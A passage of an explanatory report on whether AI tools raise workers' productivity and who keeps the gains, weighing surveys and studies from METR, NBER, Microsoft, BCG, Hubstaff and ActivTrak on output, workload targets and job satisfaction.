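Most of this evidence also concerns older tools that completed code or answered questions. More recent systems can carry out whole tasks, and researchers now have trouble measuring their effect. METR started a second experiment in August 2025, but more and more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR considers the results unreliable because the experiment will underestimate the gain if the developers who gain the most stay away. Many developers also run several agents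 at once, which complicates any measure based on the time each task takes (METR, 2026).

Better models don't necessarily lead to more finished work, though. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (November 2026) reports this result for software developers. The study compared different models, so it doesn't contradict the experiments that compared working with AI to working without it. Writing code may no longer have been the slowest step, and developers may have been waiting for decisions or for colleagues to review their changes.

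The company-wide effects of AI reported so far are small. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. According to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, the survey ran from November 2025 to January 2026, almost the same period ActivTrak's report covers. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives said it had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the previous three years.

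Executives may not notice a gain of 1% or 2%, and conventional statistics can miss some gains. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026) points out that better quality and saved time don't always appear in revenue. It also describes the "productivity J-curve", in which productivity stagnates or falls at first because companies must train staff and reorganise before a new technology makes them more productive. If AI follows that curve, the small effects up to 2025 are weak evidence of how large the effects will be in 2030.

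ActivTrak's report cites a more optimistic finding from the consulting firm PwC, that revenue per employee has grown three times as fast in the industries most exposed to AI as in the least exposed. But revenue per employee also rises when a company raises its prices or lays people off, and the exposed industries differ from the rest in many other ways.

Output has probably risen in some jobs, especially for less experienced people doing well-defined tasks. ActivTrak's data don't show that it rose among the employees in its sample, so there is no firm evidence that those employees are in a productivity trap.

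### Whether "trap" is the right word

People who produce more and work harder with AI may be doing so by choice. Nobody made the employees in the Berkeley study use AI, and many found the extra work exciting. Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* found that 66% of the 20,000 AI users surveyed said AI let them spend more time on high-value work, and 58% said they were producing work they couldn't have produced a year before. Microsoft sells AI tools and surveyed only people who use AI, but it is plausible that people enjoy a more interesting job.

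BCG (2026) surveyed 11,749 workers and found that 67% of regular AI users were more satisfied with their jobs because of AI, while 41% of respondents reported a higher cognitive load. "Trap" is the wrong word when a designer chooses to spend her saved time on a project she loves, even if she goes home tired.

Workers who take on more work with AI may be unable to return to their old workload. In a ResumeTemplates.com poll reported by the Journal of Accountancy, only 46% of respondents felt confident that they could keep up with their current workload without AI, and 59% said AI had increased the pressure to perform. Suppose a claims handler used to process 30 files a day, reached 40 with AI and now has a target of 40. She could have refused the extra files in the first month, but by the sixth she can't return to 30 without missing her target, even if the tool gets worse or she has a bad week.

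Jiang and colleagues found that hours and wage rates rise with an occupation's exposure to AI, so some people who work longer also earn more per hour. But they found falling job satisfaction linked to work-life balance.

The argument that workers gain from AI depends mostly on what they do informally. Many say they finish earlier or take more breaks, and in Korea, workers who saved time were happier with their jobs. Hardly any of this would appear in a contract or in productivity statistics, so critics who look only for a shorter official week will miss it.

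Employers may keep the gain from AI because they set the targets. In the Hubstaff poll, AI users who faced higher expectations outnumbered those with a lighter workload by nine to one. The executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues predicted that over the next three years AI would raise productivity by 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%. They therefore expected about half of the productivity gain to come from producing the same work with fewer people, whereas their employees expected AI to create jobs.

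Both cases are partly right, but the workers' share is less secure. An employee who finishes early keeps the time only as long as her employer doesn't notice or doesn't mind. Hubstaff's chief executive, Jared Brown, said AI is "giving time back to individual employees" but that most organisations "aren't capturing it as capacity". ActivTrak's software already reports such time to employers as "unused capacity", which it calculates by subtracting a person's productive hours from the expected number, seven a day by default.
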